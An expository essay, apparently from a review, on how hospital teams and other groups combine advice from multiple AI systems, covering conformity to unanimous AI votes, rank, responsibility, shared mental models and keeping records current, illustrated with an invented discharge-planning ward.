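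| AI systems for and against | Income | Reoffending | Dating | Majority right, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 84% | 56% | 63% | 93% |
| 2–1 | 44% | 28% | 35% | 70% |
| 5–0 | 88% | 67% | 65% | 99% |
| 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% | 93% |
| 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% | 70% |

If the systems' errors are independent, the strength of their combined advice depends only on the majority's lead, meaning how many more systems support the majority answer than oppose it. A 3–2 split is no better than one system's answer, so people who hesitated over it were right to do so. A 4–1 split is as strong as 3–0, yet people switched less often after seeing it, apparently because they noticed the one system that disagreed more than the size of the lead. People also lost confidence after close splits, and advice split 3–2 didn't make them more accurate.

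Tsuchiya and Baba attribute part of the switching to conformity pressure, but the evidence for that is thin. On a scale from 0 to 6, people's average rating of the pressure they felt was 1.6 or less, and the ratings were clearly related to switching in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size. Most people could instead have inferred, correctly here, that unanimous advice was more accurate. This inference still misled them when the unanimous panel was wrong. On the income task, people who started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time against a wrong unanimous panel of three, compared with 60% against a wrong 2–1 majority. Because language models' errors overlap heavily, their unanimity deserves less weight than the last column suggests.

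Giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance.

### When to show the advice, and to whom

In the example with three members, the hospital can use the classifier and still keep the members' errors independent by first asking all three for a private judgement. If they are unanimous, their answer stands; otherwise the classifier decides. The result is right 87.2% of the time, compared with 84.4% when members vote without advice and 80% when everyone copies the classifier. Using the AI system as a tiebreaker can therefore be sensible, but in Chiang and colleagues' first experiment, members had seen the tool's prediction before they formed a view. Its answer could then count twice, once in shaping their opinions and again in settling the dispute.

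This procedure needs three judgements for every patient. Another needs fewer, because it asks one person and the classifier separately and brings in a second person only when those two disagree. With the same accuracies, it is right 86.3% of the time and needs the second person for 35% of patients. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares keeping human and AI judgements independent with showing people the advice. In its model, showing the advice works better when the AI system is much more accurate than the people and they accept its advice readily. In this example, accepting every answer from the classifier is more accurate than the procedure with fewer judgements once the classifier is right more than 90% of the time.

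These figures are calculated, and no experiment described here compared groups that received the advice before making private judgements with groups that received the same advice afterwards. Giving a first answer can also make people reluctant to change it, as may have happened in the clinical studies, and this reluctance could be stronger in a group if colleagues have seen the answer. Members should be able to change their answers without announcing it.

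The hospital could also show the advice to only one member. If the doctor always follows the classifier and the other two judge for themselves, the vote is again right 86.3% of the time. But the others can't check advice they haven't seen, and the doctor's own judgement is lost. Córdova and colleagues found the same accuracy whether the facilitator wrote to one person at a time or to everyone. People rated the shared facilitator as more usable, while groups with private facilitators spent less time repeating what everyone knew. But these facilitators gave no recommendation, so the groups had no answer to copy. Showing a recommendation to everyone after they have answered is probably the better compromise.

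### Showing confidence and disagreement

Asking members how sure they are could help a group give more weight to whoever knows the case best. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites evidence that weighting people by relative expertise can improve collective accuracy. But confidence is a poor substitute for expertise, and Peng and colleagues proved that even well-calibrated probabilities don't guarantee a good result when combined.

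The hospital should at least record each person's confidence before showing the AI's advice. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, people became more confident after unanimous advice, so three confident colleagues may only be reflecting the same AI system's answer. Showing members each other's confidence can also let an assertive member sway the others without knowing more. None of these experiments compared groups that saw each other's confidence with groups that didn't, so it makes sense to try displaying it on old cases first.

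When several AI systems advise a doctor, the screen should show more than a count of their votes. A three-to-two split leaves the doctor unsure what to do, and reporting that all five agree hides the fact that they all used the same patient record. A better screen would show what each side relies on, for example that two systems assume the patient takes his medicines, and what would resolve the disagreement. This takes longer to read, so the ward might reserve it for close or serious decisions.

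*BoardroomAI* (Manivannan, 2026) proposes a system in which AI agents deliberate and people can intervene at any point. The system records unanswered objections in a minority report, with the evidence for each and the condition under which it would change the recommendation. It also separates disagreement from uncertainty, so it can't average away a conflict about values. In a pilot with 12 invented cases, the system reached a valid decision in six and abstained in the other six. No test has yet shown that people would use such reports well.

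### Rank and responsibility

A senior colleague can have the same effect as a shared AI system. If the nurse and the doctor always follow the consultant, the vote is right as often as she is, 75% of the time. If the consultant follows the classifier, the other two do too, even if the nurse never looked at its output.

In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a language model played devil's advocate in groups of senior and junior members. Some juniors felt less isolated when the model also disagreed, but they felt only slightly safer speaking up, and the difference was not statistically significant. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes two designs. When the AI system made its own counterarguments to the majority, the atmosphere improved. When it paraphrased a junior's private objection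 and presented it as its own, the junior stayed anonymous, but people were often less satisfied and felt less safe.

The second design could disappoint because a nurse whose point changes the decision gets no credit for it, and if the group dismisses her point, she can't defend it. On a ward with three people, the others might guess who made it anyway. *Voice for the Voiceless* reports the same conflict between anonymity and recognition. It also reports that juniors' experience depended heavily on the AI system's role, while seniors' experience varied little with it. Collecting private judgements from everyone may protect juniors better, because they don't have to volunteer an objection.

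Each person can also feel less responsible as the group grows. Chiang and colleagues' first experiment found no significant difference in blame between groups and individuals, but only after dividing the blame each person accepted by what they would bear in an equal split. That equal share was one-half for a person working alone with the tool and one-third for a group member, who shared blame with the tool and their teammates. If the adjusted figures are about equal, each group member accepted only about two-thirds as much blame as someone working alone. That is a fair split among three parties, but it could leave a ward where nobody feels responsible for checking the advice.

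Giving one person the final decision would fix that, but it would also strengthen the influence of rank and lose some of the benefit of voting whenever that person overrules two colleagues who are right. Requiring consensus prevents such overruling but gives tired members a reason to accept whatever the machine recommends. On the ward, the consultant could see the others' private answers only after giving her own, and write down a reason whenever she overrules a majority. Manivannan's design similarly requires a stated reason for a human override and keeps the objections on record. With such a record, the ward could check whether the nurse had been right if the patient comes back.

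## Keeping a shared understanding across roles and over time

The consultant's written reason for overruling a colleague helps later readers only if they know what it referred to and whether it still applies. People who have worked together for years need fewer such notes because they can predict what a colleague will do and what she will want to know. In a 1993 chapter on expert teams, Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed that members of a good team can do this because they have similar mental models of their work and of one another.

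In *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, Andrews, Lilly and colleagues (2022) review the research that followed. They report that the chapter describes each team member as having up to four mental models, which the table applies to the ward.

| Model | What it covers | What the nurse might know |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the team has to do | Which patients the outpatient programme is for |
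| Equipment | The technical systems and how they work | When the classifier receives new test results |
| Team | What teammates are like | The doctor distrusts the classifier for young patients |
| Team interaction | Who does what, and how members communicate | The doctor expects to hear about medicines before noon |

Later researchers often merge these into two models, one of the task and one of the team. The team model can become outdated as soon as someone new joins. Suppose a doctor knows that the nurse always tells her when a patient has stopped taking his medicines. If she hears nothing, she can assume he is taking them. A temporary nurse who doesn't know to do this may also say nothing, and the doctor will then draw the same conclusion without good reason.

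### Agreeing, being right and knowing whom to ask

Team members don't all need to know the same things. Psychologists call it *transactive memory* when people rely on one another to remember things. It works as long as whoever needs a fact knows who has it.

Researchers usually measure a shared mental model by asking each team member the same questions and comparing the answers. In this invented example, the questions cover the nurse's, the consultant's and the doctor's areas, in that order.

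| Question | Doctor | Nurse | Consultant | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the record show whether patients take their medicines? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Who gets a place when there are too few? | First referred | First referred | Highest risk | Highest risk |
| Which patients does the classifier misjudge most often? | Kidney disease | The oldest | The oldest | Kidney disease |

Andrews and colleagues describe several measures, most of them from work by Nancy Cooke, that would give this team very different marks:

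- *Similarity* is the share of questions on which two members give the same answer. It is one in three for every pair.
- *Accuracy* is the share of all answers that are right, which is three in nine.
- *Heterogeneous accuracy* tests people only on their own role. All three answers are right.
- *Inter-positional accuracy* tests them on their colleagues' roles. All six answers are wrong.
- *Knowledge distribution* is the share of questions that at least one member can answer, which is three in three.

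Whenever two members of this team agree, both are wrong, so if they settled each question by majority vote and everyone accepted the result, similarity would rise to 100% and accuracy would fall to zero. They would get all three questions right if each question went to the member responsible for its subject.

Another measure, *perceived mutual understanding*, is how similar team members believe their knowledge is. Studies have also linked it to better performance, but members can believe they agree when they don't.

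Agreement is enough when any convention would work, such as which side of a corridor to walk on. But whether the record shows medicines is a matter of fact, so the team also has to be right about it. Some researchers leave accuracy out of the definition of a shared mental model because accuracy doesn't compare members with each other. A hospital can avoid this argument by measuring both agreement and accuracy.

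There is fairly good evidence that human teams perform better when their members share similar mental models. In Lim and Klein's study of 71 military combat teams, teams performed better when members had similar mental models of the task and of the team, and when their models of the task were accurate. Studies of simulated air combat and business games also linked similarity to performance. The results for accuracy are less consistent, and one study found only a marginal effect. Cooke and colleagues found that members often learned more about one another's roles over time, and that teams whose members did so performed better.

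These findings are mostly correlations, and teams that do well may stay together longer and come to agree for that reason. Andrews and colleagues add that many experiments on shared mental models never measure them. In one, the researchers assumed that people with shared displays had a shared model of the task. Still, the link between similar mental models and performance appears in very different kinds of work, so I doubt that these problems explain all of it.

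Team members also seem to need some disagreement to reach a shared view. Van den Bossche and colleagues found that teams that argued through their differences developed more similar mental models, while building on one another's ideas was not linked to greater similarity. A ward meeting where everyone just agrees may therefore not change what people believe.

### What carries over to an AI system

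Andrews and colleagues think the idea can apply to an AI system, because what matters is whether a member's expectations lead to useful action. The classifier has something like a model of the task, but like most such systems, it has no model of the people who use it. If each of the ward's three people and two AI systems had a model of each of the other four, there would be 20 models. Only six would be people's models of AI systems, the kind that most research on error boundaries is about.

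People can also adapt to each other, while much of an AI system's behaviour is fixed. If the doctor and the nurse expect different things at a handover, either can change what they do. But if the doctor is wrong about when the classifier takes new blood results into account, the doctor has to learn the classifier's rule. An accurate understanding therefore matters more with an AI system than with a convention among colleagues.

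In 2022, Andrews and colleagues found no study that had measured the mental models of both the human and the AI members of a team. No one had shown a quantitative link between a human-AI shared mental model and better performance either. One obstacle was that most AI systems couldn't fill in a questionnaire. A language model can now answer the three questions in the table, but its answers may not match its behaviour, so the hospital should also give it a test case with more patients than places and see which patient it chooses.

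*Communication to Completion* (2025) proposes a score for how well language-model agents agree, updated as they exchange messages. Such a score might show that two of the ward's agents have come to disagree, but it wouldn't show that both are following a priority rule the consultant dropped last month.

### A manager with two AI agents

*Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025) tested whether people make better decisions when they understand how their AI agents work together. Eighty people each played a disaster-relief manager who had to place food and a generator on a map of a storm-struck city. One agent suggested where to put the food and the other where to put the generator, and each was right half the time. Each agent also merged the maps of flooding and no-go areas into one.

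For half the participants, the agents produced identical merged maps in every round, and these were wrong in six of the 12 rounds. For the rest, the agents' maps could conflict, and in six rounds one of the two maps was wrong. Half the participants in each condition first read an explanation of the agents' behaviour and how it affected the maps.

The explanation made no difference to scores when the agents' maps matched. When the maps conflicted, people who had not read the explanation made better decisions on average, and they took longer and looked at more information. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the unexplained conflicts kept these people vigilant, while the explanation gave the others an "illusion of understanding".

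They stress in their summary that the informed people improved over time. With conflicting maps, informed people's scores rose significantly, by about 1.03 points per round, while uninformed people's rose by 0.57, which wasn't statistically significant. But both figures have a standard error of about 0.4, so the difference between them could easily be chance. The informed people did decide faster and report less effort. They also agreed with the agents more often, but were no better at choosing when to agree.

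Informed people might have overtaken the others in a longer experiment. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that explaining to a doctor how her two AI systems differ will improve her decisions. It also shows a benefit of conflict, since one of the two conflicting maps was right and people could compare them. If a hospital made its AI systems consistent to spare doctors confusion, no disagreement would alert the doctors when both systems were wrong.

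### The AI system's model of the person

An AI system may also need information about the people it works with. For example, an agent that reschedules appointments could use the fact that a nurse finishes work at four, or that she hasn't read its last message yet.

*Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams* (Walsh and Feigh, 2023) presents preliminary results from an experiment that varied the knowledge of both the person and the AI system. In effect, an AI system with a model of the person aimed for the best team score, while one without such a model aimed for the best score on its own criteria.

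| What was missing | Effect on the score | Effect on time and effort |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the person's knowledge of the task | 12.8% lower | Not significant |
| Part of the person's knowledge of the task and the AI system | 22.2% lower | Not significant |
| The AI system's model of the person | 5.3% lower, not significant | 8.3 seconds and 5.2 clicks more |

People who understood an AI system could make up for its lack of a model of them, but they needed much more time and effort. When only the AI system had a model of its partner, people put in the least effort and scored worse than people in pairs where each side understood the other. The AI system's model of the person mainly saved work, and the person's knowledge of the system had more effect on the result.

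In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied a similar question with a language model. "Theory of mind" is the ability to infer what others believe and intend. The 68 participants made burgers with an AI agent in a simulated kitchen, where each partner depended on the other's work. When its theory-of-mind component was on, the agent inferred what a person was doing from their past actions and messages, and adjusted its own actions. In some groups both partners could send messages, while in others only one or neither could.

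The component didn't significantly improve the team's performance, but people understood the agent better and felt that it understood them. They judged it more by its actions than by its messages. Teams did worst when both partners could send messages, and most participants thought that messages added to their burden. This is unsurprising in a fast game, where typing takes time away from cooking. Staff planning a discharge have hours, so messages may burden them less. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and a newer model might make better use of what it infers.

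An AI system that adapts to people can become harder for them to predict. Andrews and colleagues describe earlier research on automation that changed its behaviour according to the operator's workload. The results were mixed, and researchers broadly concluded that such systems should change sparingly and make each change clear, and that their users should be trained to expect changes.

Lou and colleagues see a further risk with AI agents, which may act on preferences they have inferred instead of ones people have stated. An agent may also behave differently from one session to the next because its memory, instructions and tools can change. If the ward's agent infers that the doctor likes short summaries, it might omit a detail that the nurse expected her to see. Lou and colleagues argue that repeated interaction can then worsen a misunderstanding instead of correcting it, though they offer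 this as a subject for research and haven't tested it.

### Checking what the other person meant

*Common ground* is the understanding that people in a conversation have established they share. They build it through small checks. If the doctor says "Hold a place for Mr Reed", a clerk might ask "Until Friday?", and she might reply "No, until his daughter decides where he'll live."

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) described ten challenges in making automation a "team player". Lindley and colleagues draw on this work and mention three: maintaining common ground, making people and machines predictable to each other, and letting people direct the machine. Two of Klein's co-authors later helped develop coactive design, which also requires predictability and directability. Both depend on common ground. For example, the doctor can't direct an agent with the word "hold" if it interprets the word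 differently.

Language models often skip the checks. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shaikh and others, who had models write turns in existing conversations. The models acknowledged and clarified less than people did, and seemed to respond as if they already shared an understanding. This is hard to notice because the models are fluent. "I've held a place for Mr Reed" sounds like a reply from someone who has understood, even if the agent will release the place on Friday.

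Lindley and colleagues also cite work that found models can clear up an ambiguous phrase but miss a deeper disagreement about the task. People add to the problem by giving AI systems little feedback, much of it poor. A hospital could tell its agent to ask more questions, but answering them takes time, so the agent should ask when the answer would change what it does next.

### Three teams and their records

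Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research used three cases from 2026 to study how shared understanding lasts or fails when people and agents work from stored documents.

The first was a small scientific team that analysed biological data with the help of agents. Its shared store of notes and specifications let people and agents build on earlier work. The team also used "question loops", in which an agent asked one structured question at a time and members discussed the answer. Three people gave different answers to one of these questions. But much of the discussion that resolved such differences was never saved in the store, so colleagues who took over the work could see what the team had done but not why.

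The second, a machine-learning research team, relied on regular meetings. Between meetings, members sometimes believed they shared an objective when they had different priorities or different ideas of what would count as success, and they often didn't notice until the next meeting. Agents made this worse by increasing the team's output, which widened the gap between what the team produced and what any one person understood.

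The third case was the researchers' own shared workspace, which held their goals, instructions for agents and 186 meeting transcripts. Agents consulted the written goals first, but the team often didn't update these goals as its thinking changed. With so much material, it was hard to tell which parts an agent was using.

From these cases and earlier research, Lindley and colleagues derive a cycle that they call build, act, drift and rebuild. Here is how it might apply to Mr Reed:

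- *Build*: On Monday, the doctor and the nurse agree to hold a place until his daughter decides where he will live.
- *Act*: The doctor writes "Hold a place for Mr Reed", and an agent reserves one.
- *Drift*: On Wednesday, the nurse learns that he is moving to a care home with its own nurses. The note stays as it was.
- *Rebuild*: On Friday, the agent is about to turn another patient away because the programme is full. It first asks whether Mr Reed still needs his place.

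The note accurately records Monday's decision but is no longer a good basis for action. Its status also differs between people, since the nurse knows it is out of date and the doctor doesn't. Friday's decision is what Lindley and colleagues call a *consequential moment*, when someone is about to rely on a record of uncertain status and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others.

They draw eight implications for design. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

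| Implication | On the ward |
|---|---|
| Help people interpret records as well as find them | The hold shows who requested it, when and why |
| Make roles, expertise and responsibility for checking clear | The agent knows to ask the nurse about living arrangements |
| Show uncertainty and preserve useful disagreement | The doctor's and the nurse's different views of a patient's risk both stay visible |
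| Record the reasons for important decisions | The consultant adds a sentence on why she raised the risk threshold |
| Make clarification and feedback part of the work | The agent asks when the hold should end |
| Help the team maintain its conventions | Staff review what they mean by "hold" |
| Show the status of work selectively | Only the people involved hear that a place is in doubt |
| Prompt people to rebuild their understanding before consequential actions | The agent checks the hold before refusing another patient |

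This framework is untested, and the cases behind it are small and all involve office or research work. They are convincing evidence that stored information can mislead a team, but not that these designs would prevent it. Lindley and colleagues also cite a study by Gloaguen and others in which giving coding agents files of background information raised costs and didn't generally improve their success. More documentation alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

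### Different people, different screens

On the ward, the nurse, the consultant and the hospital manager use information about the classifier for different decisions.

| Person | Decision | What she needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Whether to object to a recommendation | What the classifier doesn't know about this patient, and how long she has to object |
| Consultant | Where to set the risk threshold | How many places each threshold would use, and how many patients in need it would miss |
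| Manager | Whether to keep the classifier | Its errors by patient group, before and after each update |

Giving each person a separate screen would spare them information they don't need, but it could also make colleagues seem to contradict each other. Suppose a small group makes up 5% of patients, and the classifier is right for 60% of that group and 97% of everyone else. The manager sees that it is right about 95% of the time, while a nurse who works mainly with the small group sees it fail about 40% of the time. Each figure should be labeled with the patients it covers, and each person should be able to open the others' screens.

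The ward could combine these screens with a shared one that shows who is responsible for what and which decisions are still open. Andrews and colleagues cite a study in which visual support helped negotiators develop a shared mental model. The case for role-specific information is more theoretical, because few studies have used measures that test people on their own roles.

Stale records need a different remedy. The ward could require every hold to include a reason and the event that should end it, such as "until his daughter decides". An automatic expiry date would be simpler but might release a place that a patient still needs, so it would be safer for the agent to ask the doctor on that date. The Microsoft cases show why such a rule might help, though nobody tested one there.

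### When only one person knows about a failure

Suppose the classifier always misjudges patients who have transferred from another hospital, and one in 40 patients on the ward is a transfer. Three doctors each see 40 patients a month and notice every mistake. If someone needs to see two such mistakes to suspect a pattern, each doctor has a 26% chance of seeing enough in a month. If all three record the mistakes in a shared log, the log has an 80% chance of containing at least two by the end of the month.

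The log should record what kind of patient the classifier got wrong. If an entry contains only "wrong again", doctors could reject good advice about other patients. Similarly, trivia players with a weak AI teammate in Kelly and colleagues' experiment lost confidence in it on every topic.

Somebody also has to read the log and tell the people affected. The machine-learning team's experience suggests that this shouldn't wait until the next scheduled meeting. It may also be possible to detect misunderstandings from what people do. Lindley and colleagues cite work by Seo and others, who inferred from team members' actions that their mental models differed, but only in simulated healthcare tasks with a detailed model of the work.

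A question loop could also uncover such differences at a handover. The agent might ask the doctor and the nurse separately which patients need extra checks, then show them where their answers differ. Asking separately would keep the nurse from repeating the doctor's answer. Comparing answers can reveal a disagreement nobody had noticed, as it did when the scientific team gave three answers to one question.

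### The cost of keeping everyone informed

All these remedies produce messages that staff have to read. If the ward's AI systems send 40 notices a day and each takes 30 seconds to read, sending every notice to three people takes an hour of staff time a day. Sending each one only to the person who needs it takes 20 minutes. If only four of the 40 require action, staff may also start to skim them and miss one of the four.

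A notice is worth sending if the expected harm it prevents outweighs the time and attention it takes. If a notice about a changed address has a 5% chance of changing what the nurse does and saving her ten minutes, the expected saving is 30 seconds, which is no more than the time it takes to read. A notice with the same 5% chance of preventing a missed heart failure appointment is well worth reading.

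The timing of information also matters. Andrews and colleagues describe work by Fan and Yen, who estimated people's mental workload from their performance on a simple side task and used the estimate to decide when to exchange information. The method did well in certain tasks. A ward could start more simply by holding routine notices until a quiet part of the shift and interrupting people only before an action that would be hard to undo.
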